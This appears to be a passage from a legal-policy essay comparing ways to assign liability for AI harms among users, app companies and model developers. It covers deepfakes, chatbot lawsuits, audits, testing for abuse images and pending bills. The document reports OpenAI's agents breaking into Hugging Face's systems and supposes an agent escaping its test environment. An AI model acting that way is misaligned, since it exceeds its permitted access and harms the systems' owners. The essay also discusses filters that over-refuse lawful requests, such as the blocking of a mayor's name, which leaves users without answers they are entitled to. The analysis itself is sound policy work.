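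Courts also make mistakes about what reasonable care requires. Suppose human review of doubtful pictures would cost $1.5 million a year and prevent 50 more harmful images, or $1 million of harm, so it isn't worth buying. If the company thinks there is a 40% chance that a court will wrongly call its filter inadequate and make it pay for the remaining $4 million of harm, its expected liability is $1.6 million, and it will buy the review. Multiplied damages increase this incentive to overspend. Strict liability avoids the problem because the court does not have to judge the company's care, although it still has to decide who caused what harm and put a dollar value on it.

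The model also leaves out new products. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2026) studies platforms where innovators compete with imitators, and finds that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. In its model, when liability discourages innovation, everyone is worse off, including the platform and its buyers. This setting is closer to the copyright disputes than to the deepfake cases, because few people value innovation in undressing apps. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) adds that rules aimed only at established platforms can deter new ones from entering a market.

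### What hosts did under copyright notices

Companies have operated under knowledge rules for decades, and copyright notices provide the most evidence of their effects. A host that ignores a notice risks losing its safe harbor, while one that removes a lawful file usually risks little more than annoying a customer. One would expect hosts to remove too much after a notice and to avoid looking for infringement before they receive one.

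In 2004, Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested the first prediction. Nas put a text by Multatuli, a Dutch author who died in 1887, on the services of ten internet providers and then complained to each as an invented copyright owner. Seven removed the text, although its copyright had expired long before. Ten providers are a small sample, but most of them missed an error that was easy to discover.

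For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample of more than 1,800 removal requests from about 108 million sent over six months, nearly all to Google's search engine. In about one request in 25, the material was plainly not the work the sender said had been copied. Nearly 30% of the requests had some feature that raised doubts about their validity. Doubtful requests can still be correct, and the sample does not show how often Google complied. But service providers told the researchers that fear of liability made them inclined to remove material when in doubt.

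Evidence that companies avoid looking is harder to find, because people rarely write down that they don't want to know. In one example from 2005, YouTube briefly let viewers flag videos as copyrighted. Chad Hurley, one of its founders, asked colleagues to remove the option because the flags might count as notice, according to emails that later came out in a lawsuit by the media company Viacom. In *The economics of platform liability*, Lefouili and Madio (2022) warn that safe harbors in Europe can have the same effect by giving platforms "perverse incentives" not to monitor.

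YouTube's later conduct fits the prediction less well. In 2007 it introduced Content ID, which compares uploads with copyright owners' files, and by 2018 Google said it had spent more than $100 million on the system. The safe harbor did not require this. Content ID let owners earn advertising revenue from copies instead of removing them, so it brought in business as well as reducing legal risk.

Abuse images are a stronger counterexample. American providers have no duty to search for them, so the model implies that none would. Yet providers sent about 36 million reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2023, mostly from voluntary scanning. Public disgust and pressure from advertisers can evidently outweigh a weak legal incentive, and federal law largely protects providers from lawsuits over these reports. But the effort is very uneven. Only 245 of the more than 1,600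 companies registered with the center reported anything that year, though some of the others may have had nothing to report rather than failed to look.

### What services did after FOSTA

In 2018, Congress passed FOSTA, which removed part of Section 230's protection. The law allowed more lawsuits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and created a federal crime of running an online service with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. An aggravated form of the crime covers operators who recklessly disregard the fact that they are contributing to sex trafficking.

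Craigslist closed its personal advertisements two days after the Senate passed the bill, even though these standards are demanding as written and a general dating site should have had little to fear. The company explained that any service can be misused and that it could not take the risk without endangering the rest of its business. In the model, a company can only look or not look, but Craigslist left the market. That makes sense for a service that earns little, because even a lawsuit the company would win can cost more than the service brings in.

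The US Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that federal prosecutors had charged the law's new crime only once by March of that year, partly because they already had success with older charges such as racketeering and money laundering. It also reported that the market had scattered across more sites, many of them abroad, which made it harder for the police to gather evidence. Some of that change probably came from the FBI's seizure of Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, five days before the president signed FOSTA.

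The law also affected people it was not aimed at. In 2020, Hacking//Hustling, a group of sex workers and their supporters, published a survey of 98 sex workers who worked online and a smaller group who worked on the street. About 72% of the online group said the law had made their income less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers, and the group opposed the law, so the percentages do not describe all sex workers. They are still evidence of harm that would not appear in a service's own accounts.

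A developer whose main business is image generation is less likely to respond as Craigslist did, but a company that offers image editing as a minor feature of a chat app might well remove it. That is a good result if people mostly use the feature to undress strangers in photographs, but if they mostly use it to restore family photographs, they lose a useful tool because of what others might do with it.

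### Making it safer to look, or costlier not to

Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk companies take on when they look for violations. Congress did so for content moderation after *Stratton Oakmont*, and the EU's protection for voluntary searches has a similar aim. The US Environmental Protection Agency goes further for pollution and, since the 1990s, has waived the punitive part of its fines for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it within 21 days and promptly correct it.

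If a court gave the image company similar treatment under the actual-knowledge rule, searching would cost it $5 million instead of $9 million. Not searching would still cost nothing, so this protection would help companies that already want to search but do little to persuade the others.

If the company must pay for the $1 million audit, it will learn about the images whether it wants to or not. Under the actual-knowledge rule, its total cost would then be $21 million without the filter and $9 million with it, so it would buy the filter. If only one image in five reached court, however, the totals would be $5 million without the filter and $5.8 million with it, so the company would run the audit and file the report without buying the filter.

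*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they are likely to escape suit, and administrative cost. The last two tables suggest that escape from suit is a serious problem here, which favors regulation. But companies know far more than regulators about how their models fail. Rules that require companies to investigate and disclose are meant to address both problems.

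California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

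These documents can later show what a developer knew and when. A published framework records the risks the developer had considered, as a ban in its terms of use can, and an incident report shows that it knew of a problem by a certain date. A plaintiff in a negligence suit could use these documents to show that a harm was foreseeable, or that the developer failed to follow its own procedures. An outside audit is also harder to cancel than an internal one.

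California can fine a developer for failing to follow its published framework but leaves much of the content to the developer, so developers can reduce their risk of fines by promising less. A promise to test every model with 10,000 hostile prompts is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate testing". Auditors can help only if they are allowed to judge whether the tests were good enough, as well as whether the developer did what it said.

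The Californian law also covers few of the harms in the earlier sections. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The picture of the classmate and the shooting at Florida State University both fall far below that threshold. A developer could comply fully without running the audit in the model.

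### When testing is a crime

A developer can audit past requests to learn what users ask for, but before release there are none, so it must test the model itself. Testing whether a model will produce abuse images can be illegal. A tester who prompts for such an image is much safer if the model refuses. If it complies, the tester has found the fault but may also have made and possessed an illegal image.

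Raising damages can't correct this under any liability rule. If the audit in the example were a crime, the company could not build its filter even under strict liability, and it would have to pay $20 million a year or close the service. As partial substitutes for an audit, developers can check whether a text filter blocks a prompt before any image exists, or test separately whether a model can produce adult nudity and realistic children. A model that can do both can probably combine them, but these tests can't show how often its safeguards would fail.

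US federal law has no general exemption for this kind of testing. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn has argued for one that would protect developers who test in good faith. Offenders could falsely claim to be testers, but requiring testers to register in advance, keep records and destroy the images would largely address this risk.

The UK has chosen advance approval. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 provides for a defense covering authorized testing, which the government announced in November 2025. Under the government's plan, ministers can approve AI developers and child-protection bodies to test whether a model will produce abuse images. One such body is the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes these images online. Approval should keep out impostors, but it may be slow, and a student or small company that publishes a model is less likely to apply.

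The defense makes testing lawful but leaves open what happens to a developer that finds a problem and releases the model anyway. The test results, like those of an audit, could help either side in court.

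## Dividing liability among users, deployers and developers

The image service in the numerical model was a single company, so it was clear who should buy the filter. But the classmate's picture involved a user, an app company and a developer. Even correctly calculated damages do little good if whoever owes them couldn't have prevented the picture or can't pay.

### Four tests for choosing who pays

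Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of law, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff made this test easier to apply. Under their version, a court only has to decide who was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result, not which precaution was best.

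Which party can prevent harm at the lowest cost depends on the safeguard. Suppose 400 app companies rent the same image model. The developer could build one filter for all of them for $4 million, whereas building their own at $50,000 each would cost the companies $20 million in total. But if one company's customers are mostly schoolchildren, only that company knows this, and it could switch off the editing of photographs of people at almost no cost. The developer should therefore be liable for harm caused by a missing filter, and the app company for harm caused by leaving that feature on.

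Calabresi's test also requires a defendant with money. Character.AI, the chatbot company in the *Garcia* case, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Lawsuits were only part of its financial trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures showing that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

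Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's technology, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A company formed one day before Character.AI selected it bid $10 million for the platform and users' private chats, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors’ accounts Tuesday* (2026). Together, the two sums are far less than Character.AI's debts. The sale was also to include the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged, so a buyer could acquire much of what the company knew about its users while taking on only some of its liabilities. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the terms. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (2026) reported an agreement on December 3.

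A third test is who can learn about the risk. The developer of a rented model can see failures across all 400 apps, while each app company sees only its own customers and complaints. Someone who publishes weights for download learns almost nothing about failures after release.

The last test is which party would respond to liability by blocking lawful content. The company behind a free app might, because it loses little by refusing a user.

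### Five allocations in three settings

A user who deliberately makes prohibited content is liable under all five allocations, which differ in who else is liable and when. In the table, one company trains and runs the hosted chatbot. The rented model runs on its developer's servers. In the last setting, a small business downloads an open model, fine-tunes it to remove its refusals and sells access.

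| Who pays | Hosted chatbot | App on a rented model | Fine-tuned open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users alone | Nobody pays if an innocent question produces a false accusation. | The victim can sue only the pupil, who has no money. | The business keeps its profits. |
| The deployer, after notice | The company can close an account, but only after the first harm. | The complaint may never reach the developer, who could fix the model. | The business can close and reopen under another name. |
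| Deployer and developer, for unreasonable design | One defendant answers for everything. | Each answers for what it controls and may blame the other. | The business answers for removing the refusals, the original developer for its training data. |
| The developer, strictly | The company improves its safeguards but may refuse too much. | The developer can charge risky apps more. The apps themselves have less reason to take care. | The original developer pays for changes it can't see, unless the law treats the business as the developer. |
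| Deployer and developer, with a safe harbor for verified safeguards | An auditor can test the live service. | An auditor has to test the model and the app together. | The business can't rely on the original model's certificate. |

#### Users alone

The best argument for holding only users liable is that the pupil could have prevented the picture simply by not asking for it. This rule also gives companies no legal reason to refuse lawful requests. But the pupil can't pay damages, and the companies would spend only as much on prevention as they needed to keep their advertisers and protect their reputations.

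#### The deployer after notice

A deployer that receives notice learns of a specific victim, but its easiest response may be crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because the chatbot falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Blocking the name was an easy way for OpenAI to protect the mayor, but it also prevented ChatGPT from answering questions about anyone else called Brian Hood.

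#### Both companies for unreasonable design

This allocation comes closest to Calabresi's test, because a court can match each missing safeguard to the company that should have supplied it. It also doesn't require a company to block so much that the loss to lawful users outweighs the harm prevented. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes a version for chatbots used by children. Developers and deployers would have to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm, test for it and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, and cites a finding that large AI companies kept only half the promises they made to the White House in 2023.

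Court rulings in these cases would shape the technology, as Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argued in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). They examined defamation, speech that is part of a crime, and wrongful death. They opposed blanket immunity for AI, but found many obstacles to holding anyone liable and concluded that the outcome often depends on technical details. They therefore urged courts to consider which designs their rulings would encourage. For example, if courts protected a chatbot that quotes its sources but not one that summarizes them, developers would have a reason to build chatbots that quote.

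If the app company is bankrupt, the classmate can recover full damages from a careless developer only under joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers. Many American states have restricted this rule.

#### The developer strictly

Strict liability works best for a hosted service, where one company sees the requests, earns the money and can change the model.

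Some risks are too large for any company to pay for or any insurer to cover, and a lawsuit after such a disaster would come too late to deter anyone. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal such a risk, even if the developer showed no malice or recklessness. Suppose a chatbot helps a user poison one person, and the evidence suggests that releasing the model created a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack killing 100,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths, or $100 million if a life is valued at $10 million. Compensation for the one victim would be far smaller, and punitive damages could make up the difference.

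The proposal addresses a real gap, but a jury would struggle to decide whether the chance was one in 10,000 or one in ten million, which changes the award a thousandfold. The Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, and that they may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. A statute might help, because the Court compares such awards with the penalties legislatures have set. The proposal matters less for sexual deepfakes, because most developers could pay for the harm from each picture and the main problem is that victims don't sue.

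#### A safe harbor for verified safeguards

Under this allocation, both companies pay for harm unless an independent auditor has approved their safeguards. The auditor might test the service with prompts the company has never seen and set separate limits on how many prohibited requests succeed and how many lawful ones the service refuses. The certificate would expire after six months or a major update, and a company that hid a known failure would lose it. Companies would have a reason to look for problems, because passing the audit would protect them in court. They would also know in advance what a court will accept, so they would not need to buy excessive safeguards for fear of a mistaken verdict. The first version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, took a similar approach, with private certifiers approved by the state.

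It is hard to verify that a model blocks prohibited requests. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 succeeds, an auditor needs to run about 3,000 independent test prompts and have the model block every one. The result holds only for prompts like those tested, and testing whether a model produces abuse images may itself be illegal.

An auditor would have to assess long conversations as a whole, not just count how often a safeguard operates. In the *Raine* case, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis lines, relatives or other help more than 100 times, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Even if that is true, the conversations may still have been dangerous.

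Companies might also choose lenient auditors, as banks chose lenient credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors. Victims of failures that occur despite the audits would get nothing from a certified company unless certified companies had to pay into a compensation fund.

### How contracts move the cost

Whatever a court decides, the two companies' contract may change who ultimately pays. Suppose the classmate wins $1 million, and the court orders the developer to pay $700,000 for its poor filter and the app company to pay $300,000. If the app company agreed to indemnify the developer, the developer can claim the $700,000 from it.

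The indemnity would do no harm if the companies had bargained well, because the app company would have demanded a lower price for accepting the risk or paid the developer to improve the filter. But a small app company usually accepts standard terms and can't inspect the filter. If it can afford to cover the judgment, the developer loses nothing and has little reason to improve the filter. The indemnity then defeats the judgment's purpose by moving the cost to a company that could not have fixed the problem. If the app company can't afford it, the indemnity gives the developer almost no protection, so the developer still has a reason to improve the filter.

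An indemnity from the supplier to its customers can help. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistant, provided they kept its content filters on and didn't try to infringe. That put the cost on a company able to change the product and gave customers a reason to keep the filters on.

Indemnities from users, like the one xAI is trying to enforce over Grok, matter less because few users could pay.

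### What legislators have proposed

Two federal bills from 2025 would move liability in opposite directions. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would let victims and attorneys general sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would shield developers when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their products. Neither has become law. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the first as introduced, and PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* listed the second as in committee in June. At the state level, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), also a bill, resembles the AI LEAD Act.

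| Measure | Sponsor | What triggers liability, or removes it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) | Careless design; failure to warn of a risk the developer "knew of" or "reasonably should have foreseen"; a broken express warranty; or, without any fault, an unreasonably dangerous defect | Introduced September 2025 |
| RISE Act | Senator Cynthia Lummis (Republican) | Immunity for errors in professional use if the developer publishes required documents. Recklessness or willful misconduct removes it. | Introduced June 2025 |
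| Illinois SB 3502 | State senator Rachel Ventura | Defective design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty | Introduced February 2026 |
| California AB 316 | Assemblymember Maggy Krell | No new liability. A defendant can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. | In force since January 2026 |
| Federal bill on AI agents | Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Hacking by an AI agent, with civil and criminal liability for operators and developers | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
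| Florida proposal | Attorney General James Uthmeier | A chatbot's participation in a crime | Proposed in 2026 |

#### The AI LEAD Act

The bill combines liability for unreasonable design with strict liability. A plaintiff who claims the developer was careless must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The strict liability claim has no such requirement and applies even if the developer took "all possible care". A plaintiff could therefore try to avoid proving that a better design existed by presenting a missing filter as a dangerous defect. A court might well require an alternative anyway, since it is hard to call a design unreasonably dangerous without comparing it with another.

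The bill's standard for warnings is the developer's knowledge at the time the product "left the developer's control". This suits downloaded weights, but a hosted model never leaves the developer's control, so its developer would have to keep up with newly discovered risks. The bill covers emotional distress and damage to reputation as well as physical injury, so it could help the classmate in cases where the EU's product liability directive would not.

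Under the bill, a deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. "Deployer" includes someone who uses a system for personal purposes, so the pupil could count as one. A deployer is also liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and may then try to recover the money from the developer. This would help victims if a foreign developer had supplied the app's model. The bill does not make developers liable in place of insolvent deployers. Character.AI had begun fine-tuning open-weight models to save money. If a company that did this went bankrupt, its victims would have to prove that the original model was itself defective.

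The bill bars contracts in which a developer "unreasonably limits liability" to the deployer or users. This may not cover a promise to reimburse the developer, which leaves the victim's claim intact and only changes who finally pays. Legislators who want developers to bear the cost of their designs should say so explicitly.

#### The RISE Act

The RISE Act rewards developers for publishing a description of a model's testing and limits, along with the instructions that shape its behavior, but it doesn't require anyone to check that the model is safe. The bill covers few prohibited outputs because it concerns errors in professional work, which excludes a pupil's use of a model.

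Its rule on updates also gives developers a reason not to look for failures. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it "discovers" a serious new failure, and can lose its immunity if the delay causes harm. If it doesn't discover any, it has no duty to update unless it releases a new version. Extending the duty to failures that reasonable testing would have revealed would fix this.

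#### The senators' push and Florida's proposal

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley proposed that developers follow the rule "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The next day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and Murphy had introduced a bill. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with the White House and much of his party, so the bill's prospects are uncertain.

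Hawley's rule imposes strict liability, which is workable for damages but very harsh as a basis for prison. Much will depend on the mental state the criminal provisions require. If they require purpose, they will rarely apply when nobody told the agent to hack anything. A recklessness standard would cover a manager who saw an agent escape its test environment and ran it again unchanged.

Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. "Participate" could cover anything from planning an attack to telling a burglar when a shop closes. A rule that covered the second case without requiring fault would expose companies to liability for ordinary answers. Monitors are more promising because they can learn about failures that victims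 never discover.

#### California's AB 316

AB 316 more narrowly bars the company behind the image app from defending itself by saying that the model drew the classmate's picture on its own. The company can still argue that the pupil caused the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that others share the blame. The law doesn't create constructive knowledge or strict liability, so the classmate still has to prove the rest of her case.

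### Three objections to company liability

Developers object that they would pay for the harm their models cause but earn only a fraction of the value they create. A developer whose chatbot helps a million people understand a diagnosis may earn a few dollars from each. If the developer must pay in full for every bad answer, it may close a service that does far more good than harm. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. According to Mondaq, the bill would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, which developers can no longer prevent.

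The argument that developers do not capture all the benefits of their models is a good reason not to impose strict liability for all text. It is a much weaker objection to a reasonable-care rule, because courts can consider the value of lawful answers when deciding what care is reasonable. It gives little support to an app used mainly to make fake nude images of strangers. The objection to retroactive liability is sound for new duties, but weaker for a developer that was careless under existing state law.

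Publishers of open models worry about having to pay for whatever strangers do with them. Anyone can study an open model, run it privately or adapt it without permission from a large company. The publisher earns nothing from each copy and can't recall one. If it were liable for every use, it would stop publishing, and users would be left with a few hosted services and with models from countries that American courts can't reach. The AI LEAD Act's exception for modified products may not reassure publishers. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the developer neither authorized nor "reasonably anticipated" it, and every publisher of an image model can anticipate that someone will remove its safeguards.

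Judging publishers by the care they took before release, especially in choosing training data, answers most of this objection. In 2023 Stanford researchers confirmed more than 1,000 child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train versions of Stable Diffusion. Checking a dataset against known abuse images is cheap, and a publisher can do it once for everybody. A publisher that did this, and tested what its model could easily be adapted to do, should not be liable for a later user's determined misuse.

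The free-speech objection to liability is that people would lose access to answers. A cautious bookseller in the 1950s affected one shop's customers, whereas one filter can restrict what hundreds of millions of people can ask about sex, drugs or war. Those people may never learn what the filter blocked, and few would sue over a refusal. Damages for harmful answers would therefore encourage companies to refuse more, with little legal pressure to answer.

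That is a strong argument against strict liability for text, and for keeping the *Sullivan* standard in defamation cases about public figures. It is a much weaker argument against strict liability for sexual images of real children. For other content, testing how often a service refuses lawful requests would put some pressure on it to refuse fewer of them.

### What companies changed after lawsuits

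Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and a judge let most of the case continue in May 2025. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats starting November 24. It called these "extraordinary steps" (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits without admitting liability, according to Fortune (2026).

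The change was only a partial ban. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a complaint that minors could still use other features, including one called Stories, in which chatbots acted out explicit and romantic scenes.

The lawsuits alone may not explain the company's decision, because it was under pressure from several directions. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered it and other chatbot companies to explain how they protect children. Two weeks before the announcement, California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots, and the day before it, senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, cites regulatory pressure along with the suits. Bad publicity may have mattered as much as either. The company may also have had relatively little to lose, since only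 about a tenth of its American accounts belonged to registered minors.

Similarly, OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within about a week of the *Raine* suit and introduced them the following month. The suit may have prompted the controls or only sped up an existing plan.

Better evidence than the dates would be internal messages comparing the cost of the change with expected damages, or a comparison with similar companies that faced the same pressure from regulators and the press but no lawsuits. Even this evidence would only show how companies respond to the threat of liability while the law is unsettled. Neither company had lost a trial, so the changes can't show whether negligence, strict liability or a knowledge rule produces better safeguards.

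### A ranking

The order below assumes a mixture of text and image services, courts of ordinary competence and the auditors available today.

1. Deployer and developer liability for unreasonable design comes first, because courts can already apply it and it reaches both companies that can act. It keeps this place only if courts treat a failure to investigate as careless, damages make up for victims who never sue, and a careless developer must pay when the deployer can't.
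2. Shared liability with a safe harbor would move into first place if independent auditors could measure both dangerous answers and needless refusals. If companies could shop for a lenient certificate, it would fall below strict liability.
3. Strict developer liability should come first for hosted services that make sexual images of real people, where the developer sees every request and a strict filter costs lawful users little. It is a poor rule for general text and for freely published weights.
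4. Deployer liability after notice is useful for stored pictures and for falsehoods that a chatbot keeps repeating about one person. It would rank higher if deployers had to pass complaints on to developers, but it still does nothing for the first victim.
5. Liability for users alone is the right rule only where no company could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. That may be true of a person who strips the safeguards from a carefully trained open model and runs it at home.
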